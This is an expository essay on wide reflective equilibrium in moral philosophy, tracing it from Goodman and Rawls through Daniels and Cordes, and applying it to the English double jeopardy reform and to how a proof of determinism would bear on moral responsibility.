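# Wide reflective equilibrium as a way of revising values after empirical discoveries

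## What is wide reflective equilibrium?

Wide reflective equilibrium is a method for justifying moral views, and also the state in which the method ends. A person using it starts from her existing moral judgments, looks for general principles that would account for them, and compares both with her other relevant beliefs, including those about rival moral theories, psychology and physics. When any of these conflict, she changes one and checks the rest again. She has reached equilibrium when her judgments, principles and background theories support one another and she sees no reason to change any of them further.

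In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy and adds that far more people use it than endorse it by name. Anyone who proposes a principle, tries it on examples and then amends either the principle or her view of the examples is probably using some version of it. The word "wide" matters most to someone who wonders how a scientific discovery should affect her values, because the larger discoveries enter the process through the background theories.

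### From rules of inference to moral judgments

The idea began in logic. Norman Daniels, who did the most to develop the method after its inventor, traces it to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) in his older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by testing them against the particular inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by testing them against the rules. Take the rule "if all As are Bs, and this is a B, then this is an A". It allows us to infer from "all dogs are mammals" and "this cat is a mammal" that "this cat is a dog". Nobody will accept that inference, so we reject the rule. We also correct inferences to fit rules. A gambler who has watched the roulette ball land on red six times may feel sure that black is due. But the rule that earlier spins make no difference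 to the next one fits so many other inferences he accepts that, on reflection, he drops the hunch and keeps the rule.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher who later named the method, had a similar thought about ethics. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether a reasonable procedure exists for deciding between people's competing interests, and compared ethics to the study of inductive logic. He started from the "considered judgments" of competent judges, meaning people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts, listen to reasons and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. A judgment counts as considered only if the judge stands neither to gain nor to suffer by it, has looked carefully into the case, feels certain, and agrees with what other competent judges decide in similar cases. The judge must also reach it without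 consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls meant to test principles against these judgments, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot test that principle.

Rawls already allowed principles to correct judgments. One of his four tests of a principle is whether people still find it reasonable when it contradicts some of their judgments. For example, people often blame a man for character traits he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise. Rawls thought that many of them, if shown that this breaks a rule against such blame, would withdraw the blame and keep the rule. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to be able to explain the mistake as well, for instance by finding a false factual belief behind the old judgment.

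Rawls (1999) introduced the name "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He drops the panel of judges and writes that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the reader and the author count. Considered judgments are now those that people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly, which excludes judgments made with hesitation, in fear or anger, or with something to gain. Rawls then imagines people who must choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He works "from both ends", so if the principles these people would choose clash with our firmest convictions, we can change the description of the choice or give up the conviction. He calls our convictions that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust "provisional fixed points", which any theory of justice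 must fit for now, though even they remain open to revision.

Philosophers still disagree about which judgments to admit at the start. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight rejects the requirement that they be held confidently. He argues that hesitant judgments will often drop out during reflection anyway, and that excluding them beforehand is arbitrary. His encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also weakly drawn to equality and liberty. If the method admits only confident judgments, it excludes the beliefs that might have led her to better views.

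### One round of adjustment

Daniels gave the method the structure that most later writers assume. His 1979 paper, reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996), describes it as an attempt to produce coherence among three sets of a person's beliefs: (a) her considered moral judgments, (b) a set of moral principles, and (c) the background theories that bear on which principles she should accept. A principle *matches* a judgment when the judgment follows from the principle together with the facts of the case. Narrow reflective equilibrium is a match between (a) and (b) alone, with only small corrections to the judgments. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires coherence with (c).

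Daniels uses the example of rationing medical care. Many people begin with two considered judgments, that rationing care by race is wrong and that rationing it by age is just as wrong. Both initially fit a single principle, that care must not depend on a morally irrelevant trait.

Then somebody points out that we all grow old, whereas we do not change race. Suppose a health service gives full care up to the age of 75 and limited care afterwards. Two people who both live to 85 will each get 75 years of full care and 10 years of limited care. If the service rations by race instead, one of them gets 85 years of full care and the other gets none. An age rule applied over everyone's whole life creates no inequality between persons. So the principle needs refining, perhaps to forbid care that leaves some people worse served than others over their lives because of a trait of that kind. The new principle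 still rules out rationing by race, but it no longer fits the second judgment. Our reasoner can keep that judgment and look for another principle, or she can keep the principle and concede that rationing by age might be acceptable under some conditions. Daniels calls the latter change of mind a moral surprise.

If she stops there, she has a narrow equilibrium. Daniels does not carry the example further in his entry, but it can be widened. She would compare the sharpened principle with its rivals. A utilitarian, for example, would spend the money wherever it buys the most health. That also favours the young in many cases, though for a different reason, and it may disfavour people of any age whose illness is expensive to treat. She would have to decide whether she can accept that. She would also ask what her own principle assumes. It compares whole lives, so it relies on a theory of persons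 on which a woman at thirty and at eighty is the same person, who can gain at one age what she gives up at another. Its application also depends on social facts. People who are already eighty when the scheme begins may never have had the good care in youth that makes the later limits fair. If she learns that this is so, she can keep the principle but must change her judgment of this particular scheme. If she comes to doubt the theory of persons, she has less reason to accept the principle. After either change she has to recheck her other judgments, starting with the one about race, because a change to one belief can create a conflict with another.

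Rawls distinguished two kinds of reflective equilibrium in 1971 but did not name them. Mikhail (2011) points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that the words "narrow" and "wide" first appear in a later essay, *The Independence of Moral Theory*. In the narrow case, a person considers only moral theories that already more or less agree with her views, and she smooths out irregularities. In the wide case, she ideally considers every theory she might plausibly come to accept, with all the arguments for each, and her sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process, but a person can compare the leading theories she knows of.

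Daniels argues that narrow reflective equilibrium is not enough because one person may settle into a coherent utilitarian equilibrium and another into a coherent Kantian one, and narrow reflection gives neither a reason to prefer one to the other. He contrasts morality with grammar. People ask whether someone ought to have the morality she has, but no such question remains about her grammar once linguists have found the rules behind her speech.

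Rawls and Daniels meant somewhat different things by wide reflective equilibrium, as Mikhail points out. Rawls thought of the search for equilibrium, narrow or wide, as partly an inquiry into human psychology, whereas Daniels separated the wide version from psychology and made it an account of how to justify a theory. Mikhail also objects to calling reflective equilibrium a method, since Rawls defined it as a state of affairs. Most writers now use the term for both. Daniels's version is more useful for deciding how empirical discoveries should change values, because it gives those discoveries a distinct role.

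### The independence constraint

Background theories add no support for the chosen principles if they merely restate the considered judgments. Daniels's independence constraint therefore requires the theories to favour those principles "on grounds to some degree independent" of how well the principles match the judgments.

Knight illustrates it with someone who is convinced that no one should be very badly off. This conviction supports a *sufficientarian* principle of justice, which requires that nobody be very badly off. The person then claims further support from two background theories. One is luck egalitarianism, on which no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choice. The other is hard determinism, on which no one is responsible for their choices. Together they imply that nobody is badly off through genuine choice, so nobody should be badly off. But the person infers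 hard determinism from the conviction that no one should be very badly off. That conviction already supported the principle directly, so hard determinism adds no further support. Luck egalitarianism doesn't help by itself either, because it allows people to be very badly off through their own choices.

If she had come to believe in determinism through physics or brain science, the argument would have added independent support, at least as far as determinism is concerned. Luck egalitarianism would still need support from other moral judgments, such as the judgment that inherited disadvantage is unfair. Independent support can still be moral. Daniels holds that the background theories in Rawls's work, such as the theory of persons as free and equal, are partly moral, and that they count as independent because they do more than redescribe the judgments that support Rawls's principles of justice.

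Some critics think the constraint is unnecessary. In a 1993 book that Knight discusses, Michael DePaul observes that a person who made up her background beliefs from her moral judgments would not be following the method, so no special rule against it is needed. That seems right about deliberate cheating, but Knight thinks the constraint is more useful where nobody is cheating. A principle may happen to fit all the cases a person has considered, just as "every coin in this pocket is silver" may be true without being a law of nature. Scientists tell laws from accidents partly by asking whether the generalisation coheres with the rest of their theory, and Daniels wanted background theories to do the same for moral principles. DePaul replies that considering enough cases would also expose the accidents. Perhaps it would, but more cases of the same sort will not help a person who does not notice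 that her belief about free will grew out of her sympathies. The constraint is useful to her because it prompts her to ask where that belief came from.

### What does the justifying?

If every belief needs another belief to justify it, the chain of justification never ends. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that are justified without support from others. Coherentists deny that justification must form a chain, and hold that beliefs can be justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that support one another. Most philosophers read wide reflective equilibrium as coherentist. Rawls encourages this reading when he describes justification as a matter of "everything fitting together into one coherent view" and disclaims any appeal to self-evidence. Daniels agrees, and stresses that the method privileges no class of beliefs.

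Others see wide reflective equilibrium as a form of modest foundationalism. Knight explains that principles and theories have no influence on the outcome until the person deliberating accepts them, whereas a considered judgment counts from the start just because she holds it. On this reading, judgments carry some weight of their own, though anything may outweigh them. For a coherentist, a finding can undermine a judgment by removing the beliefs that supported it. For a modest foundationalist, the judgment keeps a little credibility even then, and the finding must outweigh that too.

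Either way, the result is provisional. Rawls says that an equilibrium "is not necessarily stable", since further cases or further thought about the conditions of choice may upset it. He also leaves open whether such a state exists, whether there is only one, and whether our starting judgments affect where we end up. Critics have since built on these points to object that the method is conservative, because it trusts existing beliefs too much, and indeterminate, because it allows several incompatible results.

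### New facts and changes of ontology

Discoveries can disturb an equilibrium in two ways. Most add a fact about things a person already believes exist. Some change her *ontology*, her view of what exists, leading her to start or stop believing in a thing or kind of thing.

An episode that Rawls discusses in the 1951 paper illustrates both. The Inquisition defended its persecutions by claiming that heretical teaching increased the number of the damned, and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. Rawls objected that no ordinary evidence supported this claim. Suppose an honest inquisitor holds the principle that one may silence a man to protect others from grave harm. He learns that a preacher he was about to condemn never had an audience, so he lets the man go. The new fact changes his verdict, but not his principle or his idea of what a grave harm is.

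Now suppose instead that he stops believing in hell. Facts about a preacher's audience can no longer matter to him in the old way, because he no longer thinks the harm he feared exists. He loses his reason for a whole class of judgments at once. He still has the principle about protecting others, but he learned to trust it largely through cases of this kind, so he has to work out which harms it covers now and whether it deserves the confidence he had in it.

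The line between the two is not always sharp. A rough test is whether the words in a person's principles still refer to anything after the discovery. If we discovered that human action is fully determined, someone who uses "choice" to mean an event that earlier causes leave open would have to conclude that there are no choices, while someone who uses it to mean acting on one's own reasons would have learned a new fact about choices.

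## How does a new empirical finding change a moral view?

A finding can affect someone's moral principles in two ways. It may change a background theory that counts for or against a principle, which is what Daniels had in mind. Or it may change her beliefs about the cases she uses to test the principle, so that the principle no longer agrees with her judgments. The second kind of change doesn't require a background theory, so it can disturb even a narrow equilibrium.

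### Findings that change a background theory

Suppose someone finds that her judgments fit well enough with the principle that people should always do whatever produces the most good overall, whatever the personal sacrifice. Then she learns from psychology that hardly anyone could live that way, and from sociology that communities whose members give up everything for the neediest soon fall apart. *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium* (Brophy 2009), a dissertation that compares moral method with scientific method, discusses a principle of this sort. The findings count against the principle only through a theory of the role morality should play in society, because they do not contradict it by themselves. That theory is partly moral, since it includes the view that people should be able to live by their morality.

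In wide reflective equilibrium, an empirical finding changes a principle only in combination with some evaluative belief the person already holds, so the method does not try to derive an "ought" from an "is". She could also keep the principle and give up that belief.

Brophy also compares a racist whose judgments and principles fit one another with a non-racist whose beliefs fit equally well. Narrow reflection gives neither a reason to change their views. But the racist relies on claims that scientists can test, such as that some races have lesser mental capacities and that races are distinct biological categories. If cognitive science refutes the claim about capacities, he loses a reason for his principles. If genetics shows that there are no such categories, his ontology changes and his principles no longer apply to anything.

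Brophy thinks non-moral theories automatically meet Daniels's independence constraint because they are supported by data rather than by moral judgments. This seems too hasty, because a racist may believe that some races are inferior because he already wanted to rank people, much as Knight's imagined reasoner believed in determinism because of her views about poverty.

Brophy also gives a different kind of example, in which someone believes that a being's moral standing should be proportional to its sentience, or capacity to feel. She thinks primates have little sentience, so she concludes that people may use them for minor purposes such as testing cosmetics. When she learns that primates are highly sentient, she has to drop that conclusion, but she has no new reason to doubt the principle. Brophy attributes this change to a background theory, but the finding affects only what follows from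 the principle, not her reasons for accepting it.

### The facts inside the match

The definition of a match mentions the facts of the case, and Cordes (2024) examines that part of the definition in *The playing field of empirical facts*. Cordes distinguishes three matching relations, according to the kind of judgment the principle has to match. Below, "p + M → c" means that a person can infer c from p and M together.

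1. *A judgment about one case.* Let p be the principle, c the judgment and M everything the person believes about the facts of the case. Then p matches c if p + M → c, where the inference may use only some of M.
2. *A judgment that sums up many cases*, such as "in many cases, a mature and mentally healthy person who does wrong is responsible for it". Call this judgment s, and let N be her beliefs about the facts of all the cases it covers. Then p matches s if p + N → s. To check, she applies p to the cases one by one and sees whether the results justify the same summary.
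3. *A judgment that is itself a principle*, such as "whenever a mature and mentally healthy person does wrong, she is responsible for it". Call it q. Then p matches q if, in every case where q gives a verdict, p and the facts of that case give the same verdict.

Two principles can match in this last way without meaning the same. Most people believe that heavy objects fall when dropped, and physicists explain this by the principle that masses attract one another. Analysing the words of the everyday principle wouldn't yield the physicists' principle, yet the physicists' principle accounts for every dropped object that falls. Let Q be the cases that q covers and P the cases that p covers, and suppose both principles give the same verdict wherever they apply. If q is only about the actual world, they match exactly when Q is a subset of P.

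Suppose p holds people responsible whenever they have a certain capacity to understand what they are doing and a certain capacity to control it, and q holds mature and mentally healthy wrongdoers responsible. If "mature and mentally healthy" simply means having these two capacities, p matches q by definition. If not, a law of psychology might still ensure that mature, healthy people have them. More realistically, they probably have them, in which case Cordes speaks of a "decent match". If mature and healthy wrongdoers had both capacities in 98 cases out of 100, p would fail to account for only two of q's verdicts. A reasoner might sensibly leave those two for later and work on larger conflicts first, unless one of them matters a great deal.

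Cordes relates this to the philosopher Folke Tersman's 1993 account of coherence. For Tersman, a belief coheres with a person's other beliefs only if she has an argument for it whose premises are themselves supported. A match between a principle and a judgment supplies such arguments both ways, because the principle explains and entails the judgment, and the judgment supports the principle by being something it explains. Tersman added that moral beliefs often explain or contradict each other only "if some context of nonmoral assumptions is presupposed". Cordes specifies that matches with judgments about cases, single or summed up, always need factual premises, and that matches between principles sometimes do.

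Tersman concluded that a person who relies on such an argument must also be justified in believing its factual premises. So someone who was careless about the facts of her test cases has weaker grounds for her principle, however good her moral reasoning. Cordes also uses this dependence on facts to answer part of Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's charge that a coherent morality could lose contact with the world.

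### When beliefs about a case change

Suppose a principle p matches a person's judgment c about a case, given her beliefs M about that case. When she learns something new about the case, M becomes M\*. Her judgment may then change to c\*, and the principle applied to M\* may separately yield a new verdict, c\*\*. The match survives only if her judgment and the principle's verdict still agree.

| Her judgment | The principle's verdict | Result | Example |
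|---|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | match survives | She learns the defendant's shoe size |
| moves | moves with it | match survives | The inquisitor learns that the preacher had no audience |
| moves | stays | match breaks | An acquitted man confesses |
| stays | moves | match breaks | Science proves determinism to someone who thinks it rules out responsibility, yet she still holds people responsible |
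| moves | moves elsewhere | match breaks | A driver ran a red light and hurt a pedestrian while rushing a dying child to hospital |

In the last example, the person at first heard only that the driver ran the light and dented a parked car, and she thought he deserved a small fine. Her principle was to punish in proportion to the harm done. After she learns the full story, her principle implies a harsher punishment, but her own judgment becomes milder.

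When the match breaks, she has to revise the principle, the judgment or both, unless she finds reason to doubt M\*. Cordes concludes that an equilibrium is stable only relative to a set of factual beliefs. The same goes for a judgment that sums up many cases, when N becomes N\*. Revising her beliefs about laws of nature may also break an old match between principles or reveal an unnoticed one.

These definitions can miss a change of ontology. Suppose the inquisitor had held, as a principle in its own right, that the authorities may silence anyone who leads others into hell. Once he stops believing in hell, the principle covers no cases, so any other principle trivially accounts for all of its cases. Under the third definition nothing has broken, so he can't find out how such a discovery has changed his views merely by checking matches.

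### The double jeopardy rule

Cordes's main example of a broken match comes from English law. Under the old rule against double jeopardy, the state could not retry a person for an offence after an acquittal, however strong the new evidence.

In 1991, two successive juries failed to agree on whether William Dunlop had murdered Julie Hogg in 1989. The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the court recorded a verdict of not guilty. Dunlop later admitted the murder repeatedly, to a prison nurse, in letters to friends and in a custody case. He pleaded guilty to perjury, but nobody could charge him with murder again.

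Consider the rule that no one may face a second trial for the same offence. Dunlop had been acquitted, so the rule implied that the state should leave him alone. There was no strong proof of his guilt until he confessed. The rule still implied the same thing afterwards, because it depends only on the acquittal, which the confessions did not undo. But many people now judged that he should stand trial.

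DNA testing had the same effect on a whole class of cases. *Double Jeopardy and Prosecution Appeals* (2001), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, quotes a parliamentary committee's example. A blood sample from the early 1980s cannot identify anyone, the suspect goes free, and a decade later a new test shows with near certainty that he was at the scene. A member of the committee told the Commons that the public would not understand a rule that let such a suspect avoid trial (Hansard 2000).

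Cordes says only that the match broke down and Parliament reformed the principle. According to the Commission's report, it had provisionally proposed in 1999 that courts could reopen an acquittal wherever the likely sentence was at least three years. Its main reason was accuracy, the aim of convicting the guilty and only the guilty. The competing consideration was finality, which it valued mostly because it spares acquitted people the fear of another trial. Of those who responded, 51 supported the proposal and 32 opposed it, and the opponents persuaded the Commission that it had undervalued finality. People who may face trial again cannot plan their lives freely, and officials could use the threat of a retrial to intimidate people they believe to be guilty. The rule against retrials also limits the power of the state. The Commission therefore narrowed its exception to murder.

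Parliament then went further than the Commission had advised. According to the official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, the Court of Appeal may quash an acquittal for certain grave offences, including manslaughter and rape, if there is new and compelling evidence and a retrial is in the interests of justice. The confessions and DNA tests had shown that the absolute rule no longer matched people's judgments, but not how large the exception should be. That depended on what the rule was for, and to decide this the reformers needed something like background theories about liberty and the proper power of the state.

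Dunlop's case was the first application under the Act, according to the case note *Regina v Dunlop* (2006), and it was a hard one for the new principle. He argued that a retrial would be unfair because he had confessed believing that nobody could try him again. According to Casemine's *R v. D*, a summary of the ruling, the court accepted that he might otherwise have kept silent, but held that this did not make a retrial unjust and quashed the acquittal.

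Germany passed a very similar reform in 2021, after modern DNA tests had heavily incriminated a man whom a court had acquitted of murdering Frederike von Möhlmann in the early 1980s. As Cordes mentions in a note, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the reform in 2023. The ruling does not refute his account, because the court decides what the constitution permits, not which principle best fits people's considered judgments. Still, two countries revised the rule after the same kind of discovery, and only one has kept the revision.

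The conflict may also not have been entirely new. The Commission notes that an English statute of 1487 already allowed a second trial after an acquittal for homicide, despite the general rule. People could always confess after being acquitted. DNA testing made proof far more likely to turn up years later, and the press made the confessions hard to ignore. A finding can also upset an equilibrium by making a known exception too frequent or too visible to leave unaddressed.

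### Why judgments and principles part company

Cordes explains such mismatches by a difference in flexibility. A person reaches a considered judgment without applying a theory, so any fact about the case may affect it. A principle makes only a few facts relevant. For an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its consequences alone, information about anything else doesn't change the verdict. The double jeopardy rule is narrower still, since it depends only on whether a court has already tried the person for this offence. Cordes therefore expects judgments and principles to respond differently to many discoveries.

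The judgment is not necessarily better informed than the principle, so the principle need not yield. A judgment can respond to facts that ought not to matter, such as a defendant's looks. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments rule out those made from fear or self-interest, but a calm and disinterested person may still be swayed by an irrelevant detail.

Some principles are deliberately framed to mention few facts. The lawyer Peter Mirfield reminded the Law Commission that the old double jeopardy rule stopped prosecutors from oppressing an acquitted person merely because they thought the acquittal unjustified. An exception for strong evidence weakens that protection, because a prosecutor who is convinced of someone's guilt will tend to think the evidence is strong.

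When a new fact changes only a person's judgment, she needs a reason to think the fact should matter, beyond its having changed her mind. In the double jeopardy debate, the law professor Ian Dennis supplied one. Courts reopen convictions when new evidence of innocence appears, and he argued that new evidence of guilt casts the same kind of doubt on an acquittal. Opponents can reply that the two cases differ because convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Both sides can then examine whether the cases are alike.

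### Is it good that principles can change?

Cordes thinks that the method's "empirical adaptability" counts in its favour, meaning that a finding can lead a person to revise any of her moral beliefs, even the most abstract principles. He concedes that whether this is an advantage depends on what a theory of justification should achieve. If it should lead us to moral truth, adaptability does little to support the method without controversial assumptions about what moral truth is. Adaptability supports the method more if a theory of justification should capture how people actually argue about morality, as Tersman proposed, or help them settle conflicts that nobody foresaw.

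As a contrast, Cordes uses an approach to applied ethics, described by Dieter Birnbacher, in which we deduce conclusions from fixed basic principles and the facts. On this approach, new facts can change the conclusions but never the basic principles.

A defender of fixed principles can answer that Cordes's example fits this picture well. Before and after 2003, English lawyers believed that courts should convict the guilty and that the state should not harass its citizens. DNA testing made the old compromise between these aims harder to justify, so Parliament adopted a new one. Brophy's primates fit the picture too, since the principle about sentience stayed the same and only a conclusion drawn from it was rejected. To show a clear advantage, Cordes would need a finding that changed a principle that nobody had derived from a deeper one. He says that basic principles may change over time, but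 the reform does not establish this.

Wide reflective equilibrium still has a more modest advantage. People can use it to revise a principle without first settling which of their principles are basic. They seldom know this, and they would need to know it to deduce everything from the basic ones.

### Can a moral conviction settle a factual question?

If beliefs support one another, moral beliefs should also influence factual ones. That sounds alarming, since a manufacturer might conclude that his drug is harmless because he is sure he did no wrong in selling it.

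Cordes allows moral convictions some influence on factual beliefs, within limits. He doubts that we can deduce facts from moral convictions, because those convictions usually already rest on factual premises, which would make the argument circular. He proposes that a person should first weigh the arguments for and against a factual claim and believe the side they favour, even if her moral beliefs then fit together less well. If she has no decisive argument, or the arguments are balanced, she may consider the overall consistency of her beliefs, including her moral ones. In his example, physics leaves open whether determinism is true. Someone who believes that people are often responsible for what they do, and that determinism would make this impossible, then has some reason to think determinism is false.

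Tersman had made a similar distinction. He did not expect moral beliefs to overturn our beliefs about the age of the earth or the number of people in a room. He thought they were more likely to overturn philosophical theories that the evidence does not settle, such as theories about free will or personal identity.

A cook believes that it is wrong to cause pain for a slightly better dinner, and also that he does nothing wrong when he boils crabs alive. These beliefs are consistent if crabs feel nothing, and they conflict if crabs feel pain. If the evidence on whether crabs feel pain were evenly balanced, the tie-break rule would give him a reason to believe that they feel nothing, which is also what he would like to believe.

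Cordes gives a partial answer in a note, suggesting that there may be moral reasons to handle uncertainty in a particular way. For instance, if people use their belief in free will to justify blame and punishment, they may have good moral reasons not to hold it until the evidence reaches some threshold. Likewise, if the cook thinks we should be careful when others would suffer for our mistakes, the comfortable belief no longer makes his views more consistent. But if he lacks that conviction, the rule still supports him and the crabs are not protected.

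It also matters what counts as a tie. In the determinism example the two sides score equally well, and any plausible argument for one of them would take priority over consistency. Elsewhere Cordes uses a much looser standard, letting consistency count whenever there are "no decisive justificatory arguments". Suppose the evidence made it 70 per cent likely that crabs feel pain. On the looser wording the cook could go on believing that they feel nothing, because the evidence is not decisive. The strict wording prevents this, but the cook himself still has to judge whether the evidence is balanced, and he has a motive to find that it is.

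A tie also does not force the cook to choose. At most, the rule makes a claim better supported than its denial, or the reverse, and the better supported one may still not have enough support to be worth believing. The cook could suspend judgment about crabs and become less sure that boiling them is harmless.

Daniels's independence constraint reduces this problem somewhat. If the cook believes that crabs feel nothing partly because this fits his view that boiling them is fine, he cannot cite their lack of feeling as further support for that view. He also has to keep looking at new evidence, since otherwise the question may stay open because he neglected it.

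So the strict form of the rule guards fairly well against denying good evidence, but poorly against wishful thinking where evidence is scarce. One remedy would be to borrow Rawls's 1951 condition on moral judgments, that the judge must not stand to gain or lose from the answer. If we applied it to factual beliefs adopted by tie-break, the cook would clearly fail. Many people might also fail over determinism, since they have an interest in being able to praise and blame one another.

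## What gets revised if science shows that our actions are determined?

The tie-break rule applies only while the evidence about determinism is balanced. Suppose scientists establish that determinism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, determinism is roughly the claim that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. A complete description of the world a century ago, plus a complete list of the laws, would then imply what each of us had for breakfast this morning.

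Nobody has established that our actions are determined. Physicists usually take quantum mechanics to mean that some events happen by chance, although it also has deterministic interpretations. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom the Nautilus article *Do We Have Free Will?* cites, believes that quantum effects cancel out at scales much smaller than a neuron, which would make the brain close to deterministic even if the world as a whole is not. Brain experiments haven't settled the question either. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that neural activity rose several hundred milliseconds before people noticed an urge to move a finger. That suggests that decisions have unconscious causes, but a cause can make an event likely without making it inevitable. Determinism is therefore only a supposition here, but a useful one, because several philosophers have worked out what they would revise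 if it were true.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

1. *Responsibility.* People are often morally responsible for what they do.
2. *Incompatibilism.* Nobody is morally responsible for an action that earlier events and the laws of nature determined.
3. *Determinism.* Earlier events and the laws of nature determine every human action.

Incompatibilism and determinism together imply that nobody is responsible for anything, which contradicts the first claim. But any two of the claims are consistent. Responsibility and incompatibilism can both be true if people sometimes make choices that nothing determined, as libertarians about free will believe. Responsibility and determinism can both be true if, as compatibilists believe, a person can be responsible for a determined action, for instance because she understood what she was doing and did it for her own reasons. Incompatibilism and determinism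 can both be true if nobody is responsible for anything. So if scientists discovered that our actions are determined, we would have to give up one of the first two claims, but the discovery wouldn't settle which.

In wide reflective equilibrium, the first claim is a considered judgment that sums up many cases, and the second is a principle. A person can consistently hold both as long as she thinks determinism is false. Once she accepts determinism, the principle implies that she has been wrong in all of those cases.

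Incompatibilism also has an argument behind it, which the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen named the Consequence Argument. John Martin Fischer (2016), in *Free Will and Theism*, restates one version. Write N(p) for "p is true, and this person can do nothing that would make p false". The argument needs a rule that powerlessness carries over from one fact to another:

From N(p) and N(if p, then q), infer N(q).

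Now suppose that Wilson mows his lawn on Wednesday afternoon and that determinism is true. Let b be a description of the world on Monday which, given the laws of nature, guarantees the mowing. On Wednesday morning:

1. N(b), because Wilson cannot change the past.
2. N(if b, then Wilson mows his lawn), because he cannot change the laws of nature.
3. Therefore N(Wilson mows his lawn).

So Wilson cannot refrain from mowing. If people are responsible only for what they could have refrained from doing, incompatibilism follows.

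That last step is open to doubt. In a common retelling of a case Harry Frankfurt described in 1969, a man decides to shoot someone, not knowing that a surgeon has put a device in his brain that would have forced him to shoot if he had wavered. He doesn't waver, and the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Many compatibilists rely on cases like this. They can accept the Consequence Argument's conclusions about Wilson's powerlessness and still hold him responsible for mowing at an antisocial hour.

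### Giving up the principle

Van Inwagen accepts responsibility and incompatibilism, and concludes that determinism is false. But in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) he considers what he would do if science convinced him that determinism is true. He would still believe that people are responsible, and would instead reject the rule that powerlessness carries over. That rule seems to him a truth of reason, but he points out that science has refuted such apparent truths many times, and says that "a priori convictions are as corrigible as any others".

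Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping" and poses a dilemma. If van Inwagen's only reason to reject the rule would be that he dislikes where it leads, rejecting it would be arbitrary. If he would have a better reason, it is hard to see why he would have it only after physicists announce their result, since the truth of determinism seems to have nothing to do with whether powerlessness carries over as the rule says. In that case, any flaw in the rule would already be there, so van Inwagen should doubt the rule and become a compatibilist now.

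The philosopher Dan Speak suggested a counterexample to Fischer. Someone rebuilds a classic car and has special trouble with the transmission. Before turning the key, he thinks that if the car doesn't run, the transmission is probably to blame, but this doesn't commit him to thinking that anything is wrong with it. Fischer answers that the mechanic already suspects the transmission, and that the car's failure to run is evidence of a faulty transmission, whereas van Inwagen has no such suspicion about his rule.

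That answer underrates how much a small doubt can matter once beliefs conflict. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that people are often responsible and 80 per cent confident of incompatibilism, and that her reasons for the two are unrelated. She then gives these chances to the four combinations:

| | Incompatibilism true | Incompatibilism false |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility true | 0.76 | 0.19 |
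| Responsibility false | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If she learns that determinism is true, and this affects the two claims only by ruling out that both are true, the other three combinations have a total probability of 0.24. Her confidence in responsibility should then fall to 0.19/0.24, or about 79 per cent, and her confidence in incompatibilism to 0.04/0.24, or about 17 per cent. She has not found a new flaw in the Consequence Argument, and she was not wrong to accept it before.

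If we swap the two starting figures, confidence in responsibility falls to 17 per cent instead. So van Inwagen's plan is reasonable only if he has better grounds for believing in responsibility than in incompatibilism, and Fischer's objection is harder to answer here. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone is responsible, and Fischer suspects that wishful thinking makes us surer of it than we should be.

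Van Inwagen also admits that some discoveries would shake his belief in free will. He imagines that Martians implant a tiny device in every newborn's brain that causes all of the person's later decisions according to a fixed table of instructions. If we found this out, he says, we would have to conclude that nobody had any choice about how they acted. He needs to explain why a discovery about physics should not lead to the same conclusion. A natural answer is that the Martians are controlling us and ordinary causes are not.

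### Giving up the judgment

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that this difference doesn't matter. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he gives four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning directly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, the strict training practices of his household and community made him selfish. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In all four, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, as compatibilists require. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

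A compatibilist can reason in the opposite direction. She is confident that the ordinary Plum is responsible and agrees that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, so she concludes that the manipulated Plum is responsible too. Each side keeps the verdict it trusts more and revises the other verdict, and the four-case argument cannot show which side is right.

Pereboom thinks that we probably lack the relevant kind of responsibility whether or not determinism is true. He argues that a person would have no more control over her actions if some of them depended on chance events in her brain. He gives up *basic desert*, the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame or punishment simply because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not this does any good. He still thinks that Plum was wrong to kill White, and that we may ask Plum to account for himself so that he changes and others are safe. We may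 also lock Plum up if he's dangerous, just as we may quarantine someone with an infectious disease who did nothing to deserve it. But we would owe him decent conditions and help to recover.

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, apply a similar idea to criminal law. They distinguish the retributive justification for punishment, that offenders deserve it, from the consequentialist one, that it improves social welfare, for example by deterring crime. In one sense neuroscience "changes nothing", because courts ask only whether a defendant was rational enough to be held to account, and neuroscientists could discover the causes of every crime without changing the answer. But Greene and Cohen think that people support retribution because they believe in a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism. They expect people to lose that belief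 as neuroscientists describe the causes of crime in more detail. They predict a shift towards consequentialist punishment as a result, and they recommend it.

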